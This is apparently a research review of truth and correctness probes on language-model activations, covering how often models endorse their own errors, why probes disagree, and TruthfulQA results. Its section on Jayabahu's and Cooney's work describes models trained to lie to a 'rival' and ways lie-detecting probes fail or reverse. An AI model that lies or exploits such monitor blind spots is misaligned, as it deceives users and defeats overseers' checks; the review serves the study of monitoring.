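In the conflict test, the wrong answers score higher, at 0.35 against −0.15 for the right ones. But someone who wants to catch errors that the model endorses needs to compare the two numbers in the "endorsed" column, where the right answers score higher by 0.15. This gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.53 across the eight transfers, so the probes would give some warning of endorsed errors, though often very little.

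The way the directions were computed may also make the results look worse than they need to be. In the earlier illustration, correctness and endorsement affected different numbers. Suppose instead that both numbers go up by 1 if the answer is right and down by 1 if it is wrong, and that the second also goes up by 3 if the model endorses the answer and down by 3 if it rejects it. The right-but-rejected answers are then at (1, −2) and the wrong-but-endorsed ones at (−1, 2). The correctness direction is (2, 2), which gives the right answers a score of −2 and the wrong ones a score of 2, even though the first number alone separates them perfectly.

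A direction computed from averages can't use this, because it keeps any overlap between correctness and endorsement. Logistic regression can tilt away from the overlap, as Marks and Tegmark pointed out, if the training set contains enough conflicts to reward the tilt. Lu's directions all come from averages or from regressions that predict the activations, so none could tilt this way. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues found that training choices can change which errors a probe accepts, so running the conflict test on logistic probes would be an obvious next experiment. I expect at least some of the within-subject results would improve.

 

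### How often models endorse their own errors

Lu's sample was designed to be half right answers and half wrong ones, and it included only questions that the model answered inconsistently. Conflicts made up 25% to 45% of the sample, but this is weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. The kind of conflict also varied a lot between models and subjects. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong maths answers, while Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72% of its right film answers. Such a high rate of rejecting right answers may be partly due to a misplaced Yes/No threshold.

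Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give a better idea of the natural frequency, because they did not select questions for conflict. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B answer trivia questions, then showed each model its answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Qwen endorsed 95% and 50.4%. Combined with the models' accuracies of 75.5% and 58.5%, these rates imply the following counts per 1,000 questions:

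| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | 740 | 556 |
| Right, rejected | 15 | 29 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 167 | 209 |
| Wrong, rejected | 78 | 206 |

Conflicts are still common here, at 18% and 24% of questions, but in about nine in ten of them the model judges a wrong answer to be correct. Correct answers that the model judges to be wrong, which make up half of the conflict test's comparison, are rare.

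The probability a model assigned to its answer hardly predicts which of its errors it will endorse when asked to check them. Among Gemma's wrong answers, that probability predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of about 0.5, which is roughly chance. Stated confidence reached about 0.7, and a probe reached 0.958. The probe read the activations at the line break after the answer, before the request to check it, so the verdict was largely settled by then.

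Kumaran and colleagues also showed that the model uses this information. They scrambled the answer's tokens, which almost abolished Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and then restored the original activation at the line break alone. At the best layer, this recovered about 74% of that ability. A correctness probe placed at or just after the answer therefore reads activations that help determine the model's self-judgement, and the probe and the self-judgement are unlikely to make independent errors.

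Across all questions, the line-break probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the later verdict and at 0.46 with correctness. This supports Lu's conclusion less than it may seem to, because Kumaran and colleagues trained the probe to predict the verdict. The counts in the table imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the verdict itself and correctness, so the probe tracked correctness about as well as the verdict did.

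Models reject other wrong answers more readily than their own. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, and 2% of answers from an unrelated field. The prompt called all of them "the candidate's answer", so a preference for answers labelled as its own can't explain the difference. But Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the other wrong answers were mostly to questions it could answer correctly, which makes them easy to reject. A fairer comparison would test every type of answer only on questions Gemma got wrong.

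### How much an agreement is worth

A probe that copied Gemma's self-judgement exactly would reject 93 of every 1,000 answers. Its rejections would be quite reliable, since 84% of the rejected answers would be wrong, but it would catch only 32% of the errors. Among the answers it accepted, 18% would still be wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers. Acceptance by such a probe is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and asking the model directly would provide the same evidence.

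Asking the model again can expose some of the errors it has just endorsed. After the check, Kumaran and colleagues asked for the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B changed 17.3% of the wrong answers it had endorsed and only 0.7% of the right ones. These were about 127 wrong answers and 13 right ones, so a change of answer after an endorsement was a good sign of an error. A probe meant to find hidden errors should also be compared with this follow-up question, which takes little compute.

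Correctness probes don't copy a model's self-judgement exactly, and they can do better than it on errors the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Probes trained and tested on the same question set separated these errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for self-judgement. The probes beat self-judgement in all eight combinations of model and question set, and in seven of the eight when trained on the other set. They did better still on errors that varied between samples, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96.

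A model that repeats an error does not necessarily endorse it, though it is likely to do both when the error comes from a learned association. All the wrong answers in the training sets were also repeated errors, so these probes had more training on such cases than a typical probe gets. Even so, the results are hard to explain if correctness probes detect only the model's own judgement.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar advantage when they looked only at the half of claims each of 15 models was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, 39% of these confident verdicts were wrong. Probes fitted to the same dataset ranked the claims better than the model's own confidence did, with a median gain in AUROC of 0.18 for mass-mean probes and 0.30 for logistic probes. Logistic probes may have gained more because they can tilt away from the model's own judgement, but they may also be better at using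 the style of TruthfulQA's answers. For the largest model, Llama-405B, the gains were only 0.03 and 0.06.

The models' confident verdicts were right 74% to 83% of the time on film reviews, BoolQ and a set of questions about whether one text implies another. The median gains on these datasets were only 0.01 to 0.12. So a probe seems to add most to the model's judgement where confident errors are common and the probe's training data come from the same source.

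When such training data are lacking, a probe on a different model may be a better check. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.825 for a probe on the model's own activations and 0.874 for a probe on Llama-3.1-70B reading the same answers. The larger model's greater knowledge probably explains part of this difference. But probes on two 3-billion-parameter models also raised the AUROC, to 0.836 and 0.845, when each was combined with Qwen's own probe, although alone they did slightly worse than it.

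## Disagreement between probes: noise, training data and rival features

Two probes on the same model can classify the same claim in opposite ways, even though they draw on the same computation. This disagreement could be a warning sign, much like a conflict between a probe and the model's answer. Its meaning depends on its cause, which may be random variation in fitting, different training examples, or a probe that has learned to detect some property other than truth.

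### Random starts and arbitrary choices

Chance affects CCS most, because CCS starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) fitted CCS 30 times on each of nine datasets, changing only the random start. They used one layer of Llama-2-7B and read the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation for six of the datasets.

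| Dataset | At the answer | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 99% ± 0 | 99% ± 0 |
| Number comparisons | 100% ± 0 | 91% ± 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 59% ± 6 | 48% ± 2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 54% ± 6 | 54% ± 7 |

The probe's random starting point made no difference on simple factual claims but mattered a lot on SNLI. If the SNLI accuracies follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen runs differ by about 16 points on average, so on average they must disagree on at least about 16% of items. They may disagree on many more, since two runs that are both 71% accurate could conflict on up to 58% of items. Moving the probe by one token raised average SNLI accuracy from 71% to 85%.

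Probes trained on different layers can also disagree. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained supervised probes on several layers of Meta's LLaMA-30B. On claims about chemical elements, the probe on the fourth layer from the end was 79.2% accurate and the probe on the eighth from the end was 69.4% accurate, so the two disagreed on at least 9.8% of the claims.

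A common way to handle the random starts is to run CCS several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, as *OpenHalDet* (2026), a hallucination-detection benchmark, does. This should discard runs that got stuck, but a low loss is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, linear CCS probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 on simple statements and their negations but were only 53–56% accurate. For comparison, a probe that assigns every statement a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.2.

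In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger tested random directions instead of fitting probes. The random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when the labels were used to choose which end of each direction meant "true". That makes 75% a fairer baseline than 50% on those datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, which seems right.

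Roger also fitted CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% on the second fit, and it had declined only slightly after 20. The 20 directions need not be rival notions of truth, because perpendicular probes can give identical answers. If every true claim had the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), each of the three numbers would be a perfect probe, perpendicular to the other two, and all three would always agree. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could disagree on anything from 1% to 17% of the items. Burns asked whether the 20 directions give meaningfully different predictions, which Roger had not measured.

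### Refitting as a test for noise

Refitting can show how much of a disagreement is due to chance. Take a supervised probe and a CCS probe, and fit each many times with new random starts and fresh training items from the same source. For a given test item, let $a$ be the share of supervised refits that call it true, and $b$ the share of CCS refits that do. Two supervised refits disagree on the item with probability $2a(1-a)$, two CCS refits with probability $2b(1-b)$, and one of each with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Averaging over all items gives three disagreement rates, $D_{ss}$, $D_{cc}$ and $D_{sc}$, and a little algebra gives

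$$D_{sc} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{ss} + D_{cc}\right) = \text{mean of } (a-b)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero if the two methods differ only by chance. Suppose supervised refits disagree with each other on 6% of items, CCS refits disagree with each other on 14%, and supervised probes disagree with CCS probes on 22%. Noise then accounts for 10 of the 22 points (the average of 6 and 14), and the other 12 reflect a lasting difference between the methods.

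Refitting a probe on samples that share most of their training items underestimates the noise, while refitting on small subsets overestimates it. Changing only the random start is a weak test for logistic regression, because it reaches practically the same solution from any start.

A large disagreement between refits isn't always ordinary noise, either. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that CCS runs on the same data can fall into two groups that track different properties of the text. The formula would count the difference between these groups as noise. Averaging many runs helps when verdicts flip one by one, mostly on items near the threshold. When the same items flip together, averaging blends two different readings, so it is useful to check which pattern is present.

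### Training examples that leave truth ambiguous

Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural-network probes on true and false statements about several subjects and tested them on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. They then tested the probes on negated versions of some of the facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The last column shows the results after they added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data.

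| Layer of LLaMA-30B | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from the end | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from the end | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

If the negated statements were about as hard as the originals, a probe that tracked truth would score about 82% on them, and a probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%. The actual probes scored between these figures. The extra training data changed the verdicts on at least 12–23% of the negated facts, depending on the layer. These disagreements come from differences in training data, so averaging over random starts wouldn't remove them.

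In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler responded by separating a general truth direction from one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. A simple model shows how the second direction can make a probe fail. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let $\pi$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and let the activation be $(g\tau,\; p\tau\pi)$. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along $(g, p)$. It gives affirmative statements the score $\tau(g^2+p^2)$ and negated ones $\tau(g^2-p^2)$. If $p$ is larger than $g$, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on both kinds of statement removes the problem, and the paper's classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

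The failure also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six subjects on Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four on Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, counted as success, so the bar was low. Still, the trend suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's result is due as much to LLaMA-30B as to the probes. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four kinds of probe also performed about equally well, so the choice of fitting method seems to matter less on better models.

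Probes can transfer well between quite different tasks. On Llama-2-13B-chat, roughly a third of probes from the middle and later layers reach more than 80% of the achievable accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple statements generally ranked answers to MMLU exam questions better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

They also applied one of these probes to answers that the model had sampled to trivia questions. The model was right 55.3% of the time, the probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. These figures imply the following counts per 1,000 answers:

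| | Probe accepts | Probe rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 514 | 39 |
| Wrong answer | 288 | 159 |

About 80% of the answers the probe rejected were wrong, so even a probe trained on unrelated simple facts gives a useful warning. But it missed almost two thirds of the wrong answers.

The balance of true and false claims in the training data matters for unsupervised probes, which have no labels to reveal an imbalance. If every training claim is false, every Yes version is false and every No version is true, so subtracting each group's average activation should remove the truth signal along with the signal from the answer word. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. CCS and the principal-component probe did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all of them were incorrect, both probes did at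 least as well as with a balanced set. The researchers call this surprising, and the subtraction argument doesn't explain it.

They also had models pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a supervised probe trained on number comparisons rather than on the commands. It reached 0.87 on Llama-3.1-70B but 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B.

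### Perfect on validation, reversed on lies

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case in which a probe's training data cannot separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then asks for it, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

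One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards to play the game, lied to the rival every time. On the rival conversations, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the true value, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had hidden or lost it.

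An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, which ordinary noise would not produce. Testing the probe on more ally conversations would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals. One probe was trained on ally conversations under the system prompt used in the test, and the other on ally conversations under a different one. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

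This makes the results of refitting harder to interpret as a test. Across 14 system prompts, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who saw only the refitted probes' results might conclude that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth, when much of the change was in the probes.

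The score of 1.000 for the probe trained on both kinds of conversation is weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may simply read a stored copy of it. The probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying wouldn't have. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe was then at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in that version.

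In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors based on activations or output probabilities on models that had been trained to lie and whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.50–0.65 on these models, down from 0.81–0.85 when a prompt induced the lying. Jayabahu's result doesn't explain this drop, but it means the drop alone can't show that the models had stopped representing the truth.

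### Why unsupervised probes pick up other features

The CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other yes–no properties. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a very short argument. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let the probe give $p^{+}=h$ to the Yes version and $p^{-}=1-h$ to the No version. Then the loss is

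$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0$$

A probe for animals has the same CCS loss as a perfect truth probe, because both reach the minimum of zero. A second theorem shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives any other set of verdicts with exactly the same loss, after a small correction that makes the loss symmetrical. The theorems don't show that CCS will find such probes in practice, because a linear probe can only use properties that the activations represent in a suitable way.

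Experiments show that a probe sometimes picks up a rival feature instead of the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The principal-component probe then separated the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. Many of the 50 CCS runs also separated the prompts by the added word, with 100% accuracy, but other runs that differed only in their random start did not.

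Next they added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This test is a little unfair because the prompt also said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, so representing her answer prominently would help a model predict the text that follows. A subtler version only described Alice's anti-capitalist views in general terms, and almost half of the CCS runs still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

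Schouten and Bloem's experiments help to explain why CCS picks up prominent features. They fitted probes with one term of the loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. The confidence term, which is meant only to rule out answers of 0.5, gave average accuracies of 81–100% on its own, while the consistency term gave only 60–70%. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore works when truth is one of the most prominent differences in the data, and is likely to pick up something else when it isn't.

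Different unsupervised methods can also pick out different features. When probes read the model's activations at the full stop after claims about cities, the median CCS run was 98% accurate and the principal-component probe was 51% accurate. These accuracies imply that the two disagreed on 47–51% of the claims and that CCS was right in at least 96% of those disagreements. A random start can't explain the principal-component probe's low accuracy, because the method doesn't use one.

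EleutherAI, a research group, tried to make unsupervised probes more robust by adding some labels and a requirement that paraphrases receive similar scores. It tested the probes on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the difference between class means and 0.611 for the principal-component method.

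### A professor's opinion in a maths problem

Random words at the end of a review are an artificial distraction. Canavan and colleagues used more realistic distractions and compared many more methods, including ways of reading the output. The model in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, and it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Method | How it scores a claim | Truth labels |
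|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Score for the positive answer word minus the negative one | None |
| Prompt with randomly labelled examples | The same | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The same, with examples labelled by the model's own earlier answers | None |
| Random probe, CCS, principal component | Position along the probe's direction | Orientation only |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Supervised probe trained on number comparisons | Easy task |
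| CCS plus easy labels | One probe fitted to both losses at once | Easy task |
| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | Orientation, or easy task |
| Prompt with correct examples, supervised probe | Upper limits for comparison | Same task |

Each GSM8K problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues changed one thing at a time and chose at random which solution the change applied to. In one version, the prompt attributed one solution's answer to a professor. In another, one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In a third, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

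The professor's opinion cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The punctuation change left most within 5 points of their original accuracy, and the tense change left most within 2. The authors suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, but they did not measure salience separately. A professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is also normally evidence about the right answer. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might sensibly rely on the professor, and a probe may partly reflect that.

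A fall of 10 points also reflects a larger change in the verdicts, because the professor is right half the time. Suppose a probe was 80% accurate and then followed the professor on a random third of the problems. Its accuracy on those problems would fall to 50%, lowering its overall accuracy by 10 points. But about 17% of all its verdicts would change, 13% from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would therefore show much more of the professor's influence than comparing the two accuracies.

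Methods based on the output also performed worse. An output and a probe could therefore both follow the professor to the same wrong solution, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Lu's experiments showed that the model's own judgement of an answer can act as a rival feature in a similar way.

Role-play causes related failures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. When the characters differ, a probe may be able to score well just by detecting which character is speaking.

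### Combining probes without knowing which to trust

If different probes pick up different features, combining the probes might recover truth even when the most prominent feature is something else. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting adds probes to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training items, and −1 otherwise. Without the negative weights, probes that point in opposite directions would tend to cancel each other out.

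The consensus may track a feature other than truth. Suppose each random probe's score has a part that depends on truth and a larger part that depends on the professor, each with a random sign. The larger part determines most verdicts, so flipping the probes until they agree aligns the signs of the professor parts. The truth parts keep their random signs and mostly cancel. Under these assumptions, consensus weighting strengthens whichever feature was already the most prominent.

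The other method weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy task, number comparisons:

$$\text{weight} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}-0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. This should favour probes related to truth. But the number comparisons don't include a professor, so a probe that tracks truth there but follows the professor when one is present would also get a high weight.

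The ensembles were more robust to some of the distracting features, but none worked reliably across the tests. On one set of political statements, only ensembles of principal components tracked accuracy more closely than they tracked political leaning. Rescaling the probes' scores to have equal spread worsened results on the professor test. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed removing distracting features before fitting the probe, by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor test, it did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component probe.

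### Which probe is right when two disagree

Canavan and colleagues report how accurate each combined score was, but not how often the probes in it disagreed or which were right when they did. The other comparisons of probes on a single model, by Roger, Farquhar, Schouten, Bao, Jayabahu and their colleagues, don't count this either. Liu and colleagues did sort individual items by whether the probe or the model's output was right, but they didn't compare one probe with another.

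The closest evidence comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured probes on different models. After matching how often the probes and the models' outputs classified claims as true, they found that two mass-mean probes both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two models' outputs. For logistic probes, the figures were 8.8% and 14.5%. Choosing models from different families changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Probes on different models therefore share fewer of these errors than the models' answers do, but two probes on one model could share many more.

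Overall accuracy can't show why two probes disagree, because equally accurate probes are each right in exactly half of their disagreements, whatever the cause. Disagreement could still be useful if the model's own answers were wrong unusually often on those items, and researchers could check this with the verdicts they already have.

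## Disagreement on common misconceptions

Disagreement can flag a popular falsehood only if the model has also learned the correction. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which is not an ideal test.

### What TruthfulQA contains

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. One is "Where is Walt Disney's body?" The true answers mention his cremation or the cemetery in Glendale, California, and the false ones place him in a freezer or under a Disneyland ride. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers common enough in the training text that a model can give them by imitating people well.

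GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China. When Lin and colleagues asked about chocolate chip cookies instead, it correctly answered the United States, so the form of the question did not cause the error. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. The largest models from four families all gave a false, informative answer to the same 25% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been about 18%, given how often each model gave such answers overall.

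Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and 437 of the 817 questions went through this filter. The filter favours probes in any comparison with the model's outputs. If researchers pick questions because a model's output gets them wrong, almost any other way of extracting its answers will look better on those questions, even if it is no more accurate overall. The bias should be weaker for other models, but similar models tend to repeat the same falsehoods.

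Only 100 of the questions are in the "Misconceptions" category. Others concern fiction, proverbs or myths. For example, the benchmark labels as false the answer that a monkey's paw is a talisman that grants wishes, but a model that gives this answer may be describing the well-known story. Some labels are also doubtful. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the benchmark on 7 of them, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those were the checker's mistakes.

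The benchmark is also becoming dated. In 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful on it. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post that introduced a two-option version, found that the most capable models now often score highest. The post also mentions that developers may use such questions to guide a model's later training. If a current model has learned to answer these questions correctly, its output contains few of these errors for a probe to detect.

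### Two models, two probes

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets: simple facts, film reviews, BoolQ, RTE (whether one text implies another) and TruthfulQA. For TruthfulQA, they combined questions with candidate answers to make 1,634 claims. For the output reading, they took the probability of Yes after "Is this claim true?", with no examples and no written reasoning. The probes used the difference between the final-layer activations for an appended Yes and an appended No.

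They always counted errors shared by two different models, so their coverage figures do not measure the share of a model's errors that its own probe would expose.

On average, two probes disagreed on only 39–43% of the more accurate probe's errors. The probes' errors were also at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. The gap was only 0.03 for mass-mean probes, but 0.12 for logistic probes. Some of the 0.12 gap comes from training both logistic probes on the same examples, since refitting them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.04.

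Two mass-mean probes still shared fewer errors than two outputs, because each probe was more accurate. If errors were independent, two outputs would both be wrong on 9.3% of false claims, and two probes on 5.4%. Correlation between errors added a similar amount to each figure (4.0 percentage points for outputs and 3.7 for probes).

The improvement was largest on TruthfulQA, where two outputs both accepted 21.0% of the false claims and two mass-mean probes both accepted 10.2%. Probes and outputs did about equally well on simple facts, and the mass-mean probes did slightly worse on BoolQ. These comparisons again match outputs and probes on how often they accept claims, so a general bias toward Yes does not explain the difference.

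The first two columns of figures below are averages over pairs of mass-mean probes. The other two are rough estimates calculated from those averages, assuming both probes in a pair are equally accurate.

| Dataset | Both probes accept a false claim | Error correlation | Implied error rate on false claims | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 4.0% | 0.36 | 10% | 58% |
| Film reviews | 6.1% | 0.43 | 12% | 50% |
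| BoolQ | 11.4% | 0.23 | 26% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.2% | 0.19 | 26% | 60% |

The implied coverage is too high, because real pairs are rarely equally accurate and unequal error rates lower coverage. But it provides no evidence that disagreement works worse on TruthfulQA than elsewhere. The same calculation for two outputs on TruthfulQA gives coverage of about 46%. In this calculation, the probes' lower error rates account for about nine tenths of the fall from 21.0% to 10.2%, and their less correlated errors account for the rest.

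The low correlation on TruthfulQA is only weak evidence against the idea that misconceptions are errors all models share, which Gorbett and colleagues suspect but did not measure. Correlation within a dataset depends on whether some claims are harder than others for both models. If every false claim were equally likely to mislead every model, errors would be common but uncorrelated. The misconceptions would then raise the error rate. The implied rate on TruthfulQA is 26%, compared with 10% for simple facts, but it is just as high on BoolQ, where the questions were not written to trigger misconceptions.

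### Confident errors

Misconceptions are a bigger problem when the model is confident in them. In the half of the claims that each model was most confident about, the outputs were wrong 39% of the time on TruthfulQA, compared with 12% on simple facts.

Some of the 39% may come from a tendency to answer Yes rather than from misconceptions. A model that confidently answers Yes to everything would be wrong on half of the claims if half are false, and many of these outputs did lean towards Yes. At the models' own thresholds, two outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims across the five datasets, compared with 13.3% after the adjustment to match the mass-mean probes.

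A misplaced threshold cannot explain why probes ranked the confident claims better than outputs did. This is the only comparison Gorbett and colleagues made between two readings of the same model. On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe did better than the output for all 15 models. The table shows the probe's AUROC minus the output's for seven of the models, with the mass-mean probe first and the logistic probe second.

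| Model | Simple facts | Film reviews | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.35 |
| Llama-8B | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, base version | −0.07 / 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.38 |
| Llama-70B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Llama-70B, base version | −0.10 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Llama-405B | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
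| Qwen3-27B | 0.30 / 0.36 | not tested | 0.33 / 0.42 |

The best evidence that probes help with misconceptions in particular comes from OLMo-3-7B and Llama-8B, whose probes clearly beat the models' output on TruthfulQA but barely did on simple facts. Qwen3-27B's probes had a larger advantage on TruthfulQA, but this is much weaker evidence because their advantage was nearly as large on simple facts. The model's Yes–No probabilities seem to be a poor measure of its knowledge, whatever the subject.

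The results for the base versions, which have had no instruction training, also need some caution. Their probes had a larger advantage on TruthfulQA than probes on the instruction-trained versions. This could mean that instruction training teaches a model to state corrections it had already learned, or base models may just be bad at answering a bare Yes–No question. Results on film reviews suggest the second explanation, because judging whether a review is positive involves no misconception, yet the logistic probe's advantage for Llama-70B was 0.39 on the base version and zero on the instruction-trained one.

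Among the instruction-trained Llama models, the advantage on TruthfulQA shrank steadily as model size increased. A probe may therefore add little to a large modern model's output on these questions, although three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

On datasets other than TruthfulQA, the probes did not always outperform the model's output. The mass-mean probe ranked confident claims worse than the output did for four of the 15 models on simple facts, and for another four on RTE. The worst result was for the base version of Qwen3-8B on RTE, where the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.22 below the output's.

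### Probes that learned from the same benchmark

All of these probes were trained on labelled TruthfulQA claims, while the outputs used no labels. Gorbett and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same half of the data, so the probes could not memorise the answer to a test question, but they could still learn how the benchmark's true answers differ in style from its false ones. In the two-option version, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, according to *Judging by the cover*. True answers often open this way because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "No". A probe can therefore score well by rejecting confident positive statements, whatever they are about.

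Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had seen no examples from it. They suspected that even a few examples in the prompt would make a model look more truthful than it is in ordinary use. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled claims raises the same concern.

In *judging by the cover*, five of nine classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's labels chose the false answer more than half the time when the style of true and false answers was reversed. Each used the internal representations of a different model. A language model wrote the 131 reversed pairs on the same topics as TruthfulQA. The false answers contained the negations, hedges and extra words typical of TruthfulQA's true answers, and the true answers were short positive statements. The classifier on Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% on neutral factual questions in a natural style.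 Training it on a subset of TruthfulQA with most of the stylistic differences removed raised its accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, which is close to chance.

These classifiers differ from the probes of Gorbett and colleagues, which subtract the No activation from the Yes activation and may lose some information about style as a result. Testing those probes on the 131 reversed pairs would be an easy and useful check.

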